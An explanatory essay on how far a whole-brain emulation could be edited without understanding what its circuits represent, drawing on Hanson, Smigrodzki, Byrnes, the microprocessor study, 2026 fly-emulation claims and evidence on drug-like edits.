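# How far a whole-brain emulation could be edited without understanding it

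## What is an opaque brain emulation, and what could be changed in it?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that behaves as the original would. Engineers would scan a brain, work out how each kind of cell in it responds to its inputs, and run the result on a computer. They might do this without learning how the cells together produce a memory, a wish or a skill. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls such a model an "em", has written at length about a society in which ems do most of the work. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked him where an artificial mind would get its desires. Hanson answered that ems would inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code" of human evolution and so keep mostly the human range. Whether that holds depends on how much people could change in an emulation without understanding it.

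Hanson judges an emulation by its behaviour: given the same incoming signals, a good one sends out close to the same signals as the original brain, well enough that one could hold a conversation with it and hire it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that merely matches the outputs a simulation. To count as an emulation, the model must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may reproduce the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there is none.

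An editor has reason to prefer the stricter definition. If someone weakens every receptor of one type in the model, doctors' knowledge of drugs that block that receptor can help predict the result only if the model's behaviour arises in the way the brain's does. The diary model has no receptors, so this edit could not be made to it.

### Copying the parts and understanding the whole

Hanson told Horgan that emulation needs three technologies: brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, signal-processing models for every kind of brain cell, and cheap computers. He thought that none of them was good enough yet, but that all three probably would be within about a century.

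The scan records which neurons connect to which, and at present it destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image them, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy is much better at showing shape than chemistry. It captures little about which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels a cell has, both of which help determine how strongly the synapse acts.

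A component model fills in the behaviour of each part. One of the simplest in use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + input

so that inputs push the voltage up or down while it leaks back towards its resting value V₀, at a pace set by the time constant τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to its neighbours and resets. More detailed models follow individual ion channels or divide the neuron into compartments.

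Neither the scan nor the component models need to include any account of what the brain is thinking. Hanson compares this to moving old software to a new machine. A programmer can study the old program and write an imitation, or can write an emulator that makes the new machine act like the old one and then run the program unchanged. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of a 2026 claim discussed below, gives the example of *Banjo-Kazooie*, a Nintendo 64 game that people now play on laptops. The emulator's programmer has to know exactly what the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware do, which corresponds to having component models. The programmer doesn't need to know where the game stores the hero's remaining lives or which lines of code open a door. That knowledge would correspond to interpretive understanding, which means knowing what a circuit or pattern of activity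 represents and does for the mind, beyond how its parts behave.

An emulation is opaque when its makers have models of the brain's components but little understanding of what the components' activity means. Critics dispute whether the two can be separated as cleanly in a brain as in a game console, and the next section covers their arguments.

### What an editor could do without reading anything

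An edit is any deliberate change to an emulation's stored state or to the rules it runs by. Since the emulation is a file and a program, its owner could read and overwrite every value in it, copy it, pause it, and go back to a saved state if a change went badly. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to living brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution; the best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in a worm.

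The owner could also change the emulation's speed. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through 1,000 years of subjective time in one calendar year. Today's large brain models run slower than real brains. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China that used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120 of natural speed. At that rate, the five minutes of brain time it covered would have taken ten hours.

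The ability to repeat a run exactly may be the most useful one for testing edits. Two copies started from the same saved state, with the same inputs and the same sequence of random numbers, will do the same thing. If an editor changes one value in one copy, any difference that follows comes from that change. The surroundings also have to repeat, which is easy in a virtual room but impossible once the emulation is talking to somebody outside it.

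These powers do not show the editor which value to change. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, according to the McGovern Institute, more than 100 trillion connections. One entry in the file might give the strength of the synapse from neuron 41,203,557 to neuron 9,018,442. The component model determines exactly how that number affects the receiving neuron, but the editor cannot tell from the entry whether the synapse is involved in a fear of dogs, the grip of the left hand, or both.

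An editor could not test every possible change. At a million single-connection changes per second, altering each of 100 trillion connections once would take about three years, and most of those changes would probably be too small to notice. Testing every pair of connections, of which there are about 5 × 10²⁷, would take more than a hundred trillion years at the same rate.

Labels have to come from elsewhere, usually from experiments. Researchers know that two fly neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, help to steer a walking fly because they studied those cells in living animals. Even these labels are partial. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) cautions that such neurons work in networks rather than each controlling one behaviour.

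### Four kinds of edit

Edits differ in how the editor decides what to change.

A *global parameter change* shifts one quantity for a whole class of parts, such as the strength of every receptor of one type. Making such a change can require little knowledge of the brain, as the fly brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 shows. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron in the model has the same threshold and time constant. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is w × Aᵢⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them, with a minus sign if they inhibit, and w is a single constant for the entire brain. An editor who knows only that w exists can change it and so alter every connection, whereas changing a single Aᵢⱼ requires choosing which connection to alter.

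*Selection* means keeping the people or variants that score best on a test. A variant is a copy that differs from its source through an edit, training or experience. An editor can select without directly changing any synapses, for example by scanning the best of a thousand applicants, or by giving a hundred copies of one person different experiences for a month and keeping the one that is calmest afterward.

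*Search* also uses the scores to decide which variants to generate next. It can work by trial and error, which is how Shiu's group set w. Or it can follow a gradient, the direction in which to change many parameters together to improve the score fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer brain-simulation software can compute gradients automatically. Researchers use these gradients to fit models to data, rather than to improve an emulated person.

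In the last kind, *edits guided by meaning*, the editor changes something because of what it represents. Mineault describes a ring of neurons in the fly brain that acts as a compass. As the fly turns, a patch of activity moves around the ring. Someone who knows this could move the patch and expect the fly to behave as if it faced another way. Someone with only the table of connections would see only that some neurons became active and others fell silent.

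Only edits guided by meaning need interpretive understanding. The others need component models at most, though selection and search also need a test that measures what the editor actually wants, which may be harder to supply. These kinds of edits overlap in practice, since a search can run over global parameters, and partial understanding of a circuit can narrow a search to that circuit.

### How far emulation had come by late 2026

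The table shows where things stand for each animal. It draws mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues and Asimov Press. The worm model's limits come from *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, and the fly entry uses newer reports. The zebrafish entry describes the situation in September 2025.

| Animal | Wiring map | Running model |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (302 neurons) | About ten whole nervous systems | Basic movement in a simulated body; a 2024 model covers 136 neurons, zigzags forward and does not learn |
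| Larval zebrafish | Several whole brains imaged, proofreading unfinished | Mostly single circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes in position |
| Fruit fly (about 160,000 neurons with nerve cord) | Complete for brain and nerve cord | Whole brain with simplified neurons; parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse (about 70 million) | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | A column of visual cortex, about 50,000 neurons |
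| Human (about 86 billion) | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | The Fudan run, with estimated wiring |

The human entry in the last column is less advanced than it looks, because it was more a test of computers than a copy of anyone's brain. The Fudan team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. They also cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, which Asimov Press puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

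Mapping has advanced fastest in the fly. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map that joins the fly's brain to its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). In September a second group published a map of the male's brain and nerve cord (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives that map more than 166,000 neurons, 11,691 cell types and about 125 million connections. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million connections, and neither article explains the difference. Even with two complete maps, researchers still cannot tell how much wiring varies from one fly to the next, which is a serious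 problem for anyone hoping to copy a particular individual.

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding beside a display of its brain activity, and the chief executive wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account is far more modest. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model, which has about 140,000 simplified neurons. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. A real fly has over 1,000 of them. The software passes the result to movement controllers that had already learned to imitate flies. The body then moves, which changes its sensory input, and the loop repeats. Eon Systems writes that its team chose the links between brain and body somewhat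 arbitrarily by hand, that the visual activity on display is "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

An independent commentary, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, went further, arguing that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video because the controllers could already walk and groom. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a preprint called *The digital sphinx* made a similar point with an experiment in which a network based on a worm's wiring learned to drive a fly's body, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported. So a body that moves convincingly is weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had urged the company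 not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and Hanson, another adviser, reposted the remark, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

The September map includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked, and within days hobbyists had connected simulations based on the map to video games. Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies." He looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, works on only a single track, as its creator conceded.

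No brain model yet contains everything that Asimov Press considers necessary: the wiring, certain non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with use. An editor cannot adjust what a model leaves out. A model without serotonin receptors has no serotonin setting to increase, and one whose synapses never change cannot be made into a different variant by giving it different experiences. In Shiu's fly model, an editor can change every synapse count and the constant w, and see the effects in a handful of behaviours.

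## Why might a brain be copied without being understood?

Hanson has argued for more than thirty years that people could copy a brain without understanding it. He set out the idea in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, where he compared copying a brain to moving software to a new machine. He supposed that scientists would learn how synapses and brain cells change state as they interact while still knowing little about the brain's larger organization.

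Hanson thought that good enough models of the small units must exist, though they might be hard to find. Physics and chemistry act locally, so a synapse or a cell has a limited number of states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. Brains also keep working through small disturbances, so a model can tolerate small errors. Hanson adds an argument from evolution in a passage from his 2016 book, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Brains exist to process signals, so evolution should have made that processing robust and kept the signals fairly isolated from everything else that happens in the tissue. He says this isolation allowed engineers to build useful artificial ears and eyes.

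Hanson doubts that running the copy would reveal the brain's design, and he again reasons from old software. Programmers write source code, which has named variables and comments. A compiler translates it into machine code, a long list of numeric processor instructions that people can hardly read. A company that has lost an old program's source code can keep running the machine code for decades, but its staff will struggle to change it. Years of patches make this worse, because parts of the program come to depend on one another in ways that nobody planned. Programmers call the result spaghetti code. Hanson thinks the brain is also spaghetti code, with no comments to explain it.

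Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, concludes that ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks", and his economic scenario supposes about a thousand useful tweaks. In his 1994 essay, he had already mentioned "crude modification techniques", such as the equivalent of psychoactive drugs or even torture, which experimenters could try repeatedly from the same starting point. He did not recommend them, and suspected that ordinary human variety would meet employers' needs anyway.

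He wrote that this period would end once people knew enough about the brain's high-level organization to merge two copies or split off part of a mind, and that his forecasts would then no longer apply. In his account, copied brains stay opaque only while people understand cells better than they understand how the cells are organized. The essay also assumes that human-level artificial intelligence will prove harder than emulation. That looks doubtful in 2026, but the argument about copying doesn't depend on it.

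The weakest step in Hanson's argument is the inference from "nobody understands it" to "nobody can usefully reorganize it". Evolution turned an ape's brain into a human one without any understanding. Hanson's essay partly answers this by noting that evolution mostly left old systems alone and added new ones around them. Evolution also had millions of years and room for a great many failures. His conclusion seems fairly safe when a person must decide in advance what to change, but less safe when changes are found by selection or search, where nobody has to know why a change works.

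### Are brains more modular than old software?

In 2016 Rafal Smigrodzki challenged the software comparison in exchanges with Hanson on a futurist mailing list. Smigrodzki had spent a few years searching unsuccessfully for genes that help wire part of the brain. He argued that much of the brain is modular. A system is modular to the extent that someone can replace one part while knowing only what goes into it and what comes out.

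In March, Hanson wrote that even 100 megabytes of tangled machine code could take a very long time to figure out. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, agreed that the midbrain and the structures below it are tangled, with wiring that depends in detail on genes. But he described the cortex as highly modular and thought it probably runs one fairly uniform algorithm. Hanson answered that even if the tangled parts are small, building substitutes for them might take a long time. Smigrodzki conceded that such circuits are very hard to decipher, since each round of altering a mouse and reading out the effects takes from six months to a couple of years. But he thought these circuits mattered little for intelligence, because they deal with the gut rather than with advanced reasoning.

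That may be a fair point about designing an intelligent machine, which was what Smigrodzki had in mind, but it is less useful for editing an emulated person. The cells that release most of the brain's dopamine and serotonin are in the midbrain and brainstem, and they influence mood, alertness and motivation. An editor who wanted a calmer or more diligent emulation would probably have to deal with the parts that both men consider tangled.

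When the two returned to the subject in June, Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, asked Smigrodzki to imagine receiving dozens of old financial programs that do similar jobs, all as machine code, and having to derive a generic financial program from them. Hanson argued that making a generic brain from scans of particular brains would be hard in the same way. Smigrodzki gave several reasons to expect brains to be easier. Emulations would be minor variations on one theme, while software comes in many languages and structures. Whole scientific disciplines describe the brain, which is far more than the few remarks programmers leave in source code. Brains also organize themselves from a small number of principles.

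Smigrodzki's evidence for modularity was the brain-machine interface, in which a few hundred electrodes and some software turn brain activity into the movement of a limb. The interface bypasses the cerebellum, several other structures and the spinal cord. He concluded that people can find useful divisions in the brain even with crude equipment, and that an emulation could therefore keep its most important memories and clear out accumulated clutter. Hanson replied that one example does not show that brains are more modular than most software systems, which programmers have had only limited success rejuvenating.

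The interface is a narrow example because it works where the brain connects to the body, so researchers can check what a signal means against something outside the brain, such as the position of an arm. The same is true of the artificial ears and eyes in Hanson's argument. Neither example shows whether someone could separate a person's ambition from their memories of school.

Smigrodzki's point about the sciences is stronger, and Hanson's reply doesn't address it. If neuroscientists have learned to model every kind of brain cell, they will presumably have learned a good deal about circuits too. They already know which ring of neurons tracks a fly's heading, for example. So a completely opaque human emulation seems unlikely. The makers of an emulation would have labels for only some circuits, and Hanson's conclusion would apply to the rest.

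### What does a short genome show?

Smigrodzki's argument about principles rests on the size of the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, or roughly 750 megabytes of information. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. The genome therefore cannot list the connections. It can hold only rules for growth and learning, and experience and chance must supply the rest. Smigrodzki inferred that people would need only a few principles to build a generic human mind. He compared the brain to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and expected its learning algorithm to take far less space to describe than the network that resulted from millions of games.

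A short description can still be hard to understand, as Hanson had said of his 100 megabytes. In June he added that software that learns from data, such as old statistical programs, would be just as hard to work out from its machine code. The genome also needs a living cell to carry it out, so its length doesn't include all the information needed to build a brain.

The bigger difficulty for an editor is that the rules describe how a brain forms, whereas an emulation copies a brain that has already formed. AlphaGo's designers wrote its learning algorithm, so they knew it completely, but they could not look up which of the network's numbers made it prefer one move to another. Someone who knew every rule of brain development could perhaps grow a new mind and raise it, but could not use those rules to find the synapses that hold an existing person's fear of dogs.

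### A chip that researchers copied without explaining it

Smigrodzki expected neuroscience to move faster once researchers could experiment on circuits in software, where a change to the code can produce its first results in five minutes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried something close to this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which engineers already understood. They asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how it works.

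Another team had already done the equivalent of a brain scan. They dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulator calculated the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to start up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

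The researchers first simulated brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. About 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Those 186 carry out simple operations such as addition, which that one game happened to need while starting up, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the results that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors. An editor who trusted that label and removed one could break other programs that nobody had tested.

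The other methods also produced results that resembled findings about brains. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system prefer certain stimuli. Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they showed as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness. They then tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. This correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but knowing about them does not explain how the processor carries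 out an instruction.

The simulator was a very good duplicate, although an article in Communications of the ACM took the study to mean that we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics. Its makers needed a wiring diagram and the rule for how a transistor responds to its inputs, and they used none of the failed analyses. So the study supports Hanson's claim that copying and explaining are separate achievements. It also suggests that complete access and easy experiments, both of which an emulation would provide, are not enough for understanding.

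Even this copy needed some knowledge of circuit design. The microscope could not capture the layer of the chip that would have shown another 1,018 transistors, so the team inferred them from the layout of the rest. Anyone copying a brain would face many more such gaps and have fewer conventions to go by.

The study also bears on Smigrodzki's argument. A microprocessor is modular, with named parts arranged in a hierarchy, yet the methods failed to recover that hierarchy. Even if brains are modular, an editor still has to find the modules. A reply to the study, Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, argues that engineers could describe a chip by working out each module and then combining the modules using the wiring diagram, but that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether they form a hierarchy.

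Others found the result unsurprising. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, a post on the forum of the brain-inspired computing company Numenta, Subutai wrote that people in his field already thought current techniques were insufficient, and that Jonas and Kording's paper had no good answer about what to do instead. The paper does suggest looking for experiments that isolate one computation, or for better theories. For example, someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Jonas and Kording blame current methods for the failure and do not claim that a chip or a brain is beyond understanding.

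They also warn against generalizing too readily from chips to brains. Their chip had one type of transistor and behaved the same way every time, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and considerable randomness. These differences should make the chip easier to analyse. But brains have more redundancy, and healthy regions can sometimes take over from damaged ones, so changing one neuron is much less likely to be fatal than changing one transistor.

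### Would a copy made without understanding work?

Smigrodzki thinks an emulation would be easier to understand than Hanson supposes. Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms with AI safety in mind, instead objects that people who did not understand the brain would probably never get an emulation to work. Three of his eight examples show what kind of understanding he means.

One example is the release of milk. While a mother suckles her young, oxytocin neurons in her hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes, and the resulting pulse of hormone makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link these cells, so researchers could not explain how they fired together. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others worked on the problem for decades. In a model Leng published in 2008, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally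 receive signals, and the chemicals spread to neighbouring cells. A map of synapses would not have shown this. Byrnes points out that the work took this long even though the cells are unusually easy to reach and everyone knew what the model had to produce. Someone who only wanted a substitute could write a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

An animal that becomes sick a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food, but the aversion does not form if the sickness follows within minutes or only after several days. A 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex. A new taste starts two chemical processes 15 to 30 minutes later, one ending after about three hours and the other after about eight. A modeller who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds could not make sense of the data. To copy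 this ability, the makers of an emulation would need the right learning rule, including its time window.

Receptors raise the same difficulty much more widely. When a chemical binds to an *ionotropic* receptor, a channel opens and ions immediately flow into or out of the neuron, which is easy to model. A *metabotropic* receptor starts a chain of reactions inside the cell that can change how it learns, which genes are active or what chemicals it makes, over almost any length of time. Byrnes concludes that modellers would have to work out these reactions for every kind of neuron with metabotropic receptors. All dopamine receptors and nearly all serotonin receptors are metabotropic, so a drug-like edit would rely on the same knowledge.

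These examples mostly call for better component models. The emulation's makers would have to know about chemicals that travel outside synapses, slow processes inside cells, and learning rules that span hours, but not what any pattern of activity represents. The examples show that the parts are more complicated than Hanson suggests, which is compatible with his claim that someone could copy them without understanding the whole.

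Byrnes also argues that the makers of an emulation would need to understand the whole brain. Their first attempt will almost certainly go wrong, and if they do not know what each circuit is for, he says, they have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it", because they cannot tell which of its many departures from biology matter. The roundworm seems to support him, since researchers have had abundant data on its 302 neurons and still cannot reproduce everything it does. But they may be failing because they lack facts about its cells, and Hanson would also expect failure in that case.

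The makers could partly get around this by comparing a simulated cell, and then a simulated piece of tissue, with recordings from living tissue. This would let them locate an error without knowing what the tissue is for. But they would have to know, or guess, how long to watch. In the taste example, an experiment lasting a few minutes would not reveal a process that lasts eight hours.

Byrnes also doubts that modelling the brain's parts would take less work than reverse engineering it. He argues that reverse engineering involves at most a few thousand functional components, because the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to build the whole brain and body. There might be about as many unusual cells and synapses to characterize. In the thalamus, for instance, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through its dendrites. The gene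 count is a loose guide, since genes work in combination and the same genes have to specify both the cells and the circuits. Still, nobody has shown that copying a brain without understanding it would take less work.

If Byrnes is right, anyone who built a working emulation would already understand a good deal about how it works. He imagines its program as unusually complicated machine-learning software, with sensible names for its variables, such as "value function" for the part that judges how good a situation is. Its owner could then try changes far beyond Hanson's tweaks. Byrnes's examples are a cortex with ten times as many neurons and an emulation whose only innate drive is to maximize a company's share price. He considers such experiments extraordinarily dangerous and writes that he would much prefer an emulation nobody could interpret, one that mostly breaks when someone changes it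 at random, but he doesn't believe anyone could make one.

Even his version would remain partly opaque. The learning algorithms would be readable, but what a person had learned would be stored in what he calls "giant illegible databases of numbers". An editor could find the machinery that assigns value to things and still be unable to find that person's love of sailing.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes a way to avoid both routes. Engineers would record a real mouse in detail with cameras and sensors, then train an artificial neural network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. This would require very little neuroscience. But a network that matched only the mouse's behaviour would be a simulation with no receptors to adjust, like the language model trained on a diary.

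### The least that the makers would have to know

Even on Hanson's account, the makers of an emulation need more than a wiring diagram. In his 1994 essay, he expected that models that got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. The table combines his requirements with those that follow from Byrnes's examples. Its last column lists settings that an editor could change without knowing what any circuit represents.

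| What the makers must know | What would go wrong without it | What an editor could change |
|---|---|---|
| How each type of cell responds to its inputs | Cells fire too much, too little or at the wrong times | How easily all cells of one type fire |
| Which transmitters and receptors each synapse uses, and what the receptors set off inside the cell | Signals have the wrong strength, direction or duration | The strength of every receptor of one type |
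| How hormones and other chemicals spread between cells | Emotions and bodily reflexes fail | How much the cells release, and how long it lasts |
| When and how connections change with use | The emulation cannot learn a job or remember yesterday | How fast it learns, and over what span of time |
| Slow changes inside cells, including gene activity | Daily rhythms and effects that last for hours disappear | The pace of the rhythm, or the length of the effect |

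Most of these settings apply to a whole class of parts, because scientists study cells and receptors by type. The knowledge they use to build the model therefore lets them name its global parameters, but not individual memories, beliefs or wishes, which depend on how billions of particular cells connect.

How many settings an editor could change would also depend on how the makers modeled each component. They might describe a neuron by its individual receptors and channels, or they might train a small artificial network to predict the neuron's output from its inputs. The numbers inside such a network would probably not correspond to particular receptors. If serotonin was one of the inputs, an editor could still raise the amount reaching every cell, but could not imitate the many psychiatric drugs that weaken one type of serotonin receptor and leave the others alone.

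## What could drug-like changes to the whole emulation achieve?

The strength of one type of receptor is among the easiest of these settings to change. Suppose an editor chooses the GABA-A receptor, which carries much of the brain's fast inhibition. When the transmitter GABA opens its channel, the resulting current usually makes the neuron less likely to fire. The component model calculates that current as

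I = g × s × (V − E)

where g is the conductance when every channel at the synapse is open, s is the fraction open at that moment, V is the neuron's voltage and E is the voltage at which the current would stop. The edit multiplies g by 1.1 wherever the receptor occurs. At a synapse where g was 1 nanosiemens, V is −55 millivolts and E is −70, the current with every channel open rises from 15 to 16.5 picoamperes.

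The editor then gives the edited copy and an unedited twin the same conversation. Any difference between them must come from the edit, but a much smaller edit might also have made them diverge. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike in a rat cortical neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it contacts, so small differences can grow quickly. To learn what stronger inhibition does in general, the editor would have to run many pairs in many situations and look for differences that recur, such as slower answers or less worry.

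Strengthening an inhibitory receptor by 10 per cent would not calm the emulation by the same proportion, because many inhibitory neurons contact other inhibitory neurons. The edit quiets some cells but makes others more active by quieting the cells that inhibit them. Only running the emulation would show how the person changes.

### How does the edit compare with a real drug?

Benzodiazepines such as diazepam (Valium) also strengthen GABA-A receptors. The dose from a tablet rises as the gut absorbs it and falls over many hours as the liver breaks it down. An editor could instead set the multiplier on these receptors to 1.1 for exactly forty minutes before a difficult meeting. The edit would also avoid a drug's effects on the rest of the body. Antidepressants that raise serotonin, for example, often cause nausea, probably because most of the body's serotonin is in the gut.

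The editor could also be more selective than a chemist. GABA-A receptors come in several versions, built from different subunits. In 1999 Uwe Rudolph and colleagues described mice whose receptors with the alpha-1 subunit no longer responded to diazepam. Diazepam did not sedate these mice but still reduced their anxiety, and later work traced the calming effect largely to receptors with the alpha-2 subunit. Drug designers have since had limited success making compounds that calm people without making them sleepy. The editor could multiply g at only the alpha-2 receptors, given data on which subunits each synapse contains.

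Undoing the edit would be easy too. Restoring the saved state removes every effect, along with everything the emulation has learned since. Setting the multiplier back to 1.0 keeps the new memories, but also any habits or fears that formed in the meantime.

The editor still has to decide which receptor to change, and most types of receptor serve several purposes. Antipsychotic drugs block the D2 dopamine receptor, which can relieve delusions, but they can also cause stiffness and tremor because the same receptor helps to control movement. Neuroscientists know roughly which brain regions control movement, so an editor could leave the receptors there unchanged, but nobody knows which regions to spare for most other traits.

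### What would the slower effects of a drug require?

Common antidepressants block the reabsorption of serotonin within hours, yet patients usually need several weeks to feel the full benefit. One explanation is that serotonin neurons have receptors that detect serotonin and reduce the neurons' output. These receptors gradually become less sensitive during treatment, so they reduce output less. Another explanation is that the drugs make it easier for connections between neurons to change, and the patient's experiences over the following weeks produce part of the benefit.

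An emulation would show this delayed benefit only if its model included receptors that change their sensitivity, the gene activity behind that change, and rules for how connections strengthen and weaken. Without them, the emulation would stay in the state a patient reaches on the first day, and the editor might conclude that the drug does nothing. A model that included them could show the benefit quickly, since an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed goes through six weeks of subjective time in about an hour.

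Slow processes can also cancel an edit. Gina Turrigiano and colleagues (1998) blocked GABA's effects on rat neurons growing in a dish. The neurons fired faster at first, but over two days their excitatory synapses weakened and firing returned almost to normal. A faithful emulation might offset the 1.1 multiplier in a similar way. The editor could switch off the rule that makes this adjustment, but without it the emulation's activity might slowly drift towards silence or seizures.

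### How useful did Bostrom and Shulman expect digital drugs to be?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "emulation modulation" for adjusting an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. He notes that drugs can already alter people's motivation to a limited extent. He expects better drugs to be much easier to develop for a digital brain, because experimenters could run controlled trials more easily and reach every part of the brain directly. Bostrom is looking for ways to give a machine mind good values before it becomes far more capable than people, and he leaves open whether digital drugs would be precise enough for that.

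He is more confident about mood. In a passage reprinted in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), he writes that hedonic tone (how pleasant or unpleasant experience feels) "would be easy to adjust through the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery". So he thinks it would be a mistake to guess how happy emulated workers are from how hard they work.

Changing an emulation's values would usually require an editor to specify more than changing its mood. Mood affects nearly everything a person does, so a setting that acts on the whole brain could plausibly shift it, but a value is usually about something in particular. Drugs can still affect moral behaviour. *Beyond attention* reports that methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, reduces dishonesty in healthy adults. If that finding holds up, an editor might make an emulation more honest in general. But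 to make it keep one company's secrets and reveal another's, the editor would have to change what it knows or cares about, and a receptor setting can't specify either company.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, also expects experimenters to alter emulation software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. He predicts that most experiments would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but some might make it more productive. Experimenters would delete the failures and reuse their computing power for new attempts. If emulations can suffer, the experimenters would be deliberately making many people ill.

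Neither Bostrom nor Shulman estimates how often a digital drug would help, or by how much. The closest evidence comes from changes people have already made to living brains.

### How much do stimulants help healthy adults?

Methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil are the drugs that healthy people most often take to think better. The first two raise the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline between neurons. Modafinil does so more weakly and also affects other transmitters. An editor could imitate much of this by making modelled neurons reabsorb dopamine more slowly.

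Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose of a drug with a placebo in healthy, rested people. They measured each effect as the difference in average scores divided by the spread of scores. The overall effect was 0.21 for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, and they detected no effect for dextroamphetamine. An effect of 0.21 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Methylphenidate had larger effects on some tests, including 0.43 for recall and 0.42 for sustained attention.

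These were mostly short laboratory tests, and good scores on them may not carry over to harder work. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults a series of knapsack problems, in which the participant had to find the most valuable combination of items that stayed under a weight limit. No quick method always works, so a participant has to search systematically. Each participant attended four sessions at least a week apart and took one of the three drugs or a placebo in each, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which.

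The participants worked harder when they took the drugs. With methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out of the knapsack six more times. Dextroamphetamine had a similar effect, while modafinil's was smaller and may have been due to chance. Yet they did not find the best combination more often, and the total value they reached fell slightly. On all three drugs, each move added less value than on placebo. Their first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were choosing items more haphazardly.

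A manager who judged by hours worked would probably think these drugs a success. So might an editor who scored emulations by their persistence.

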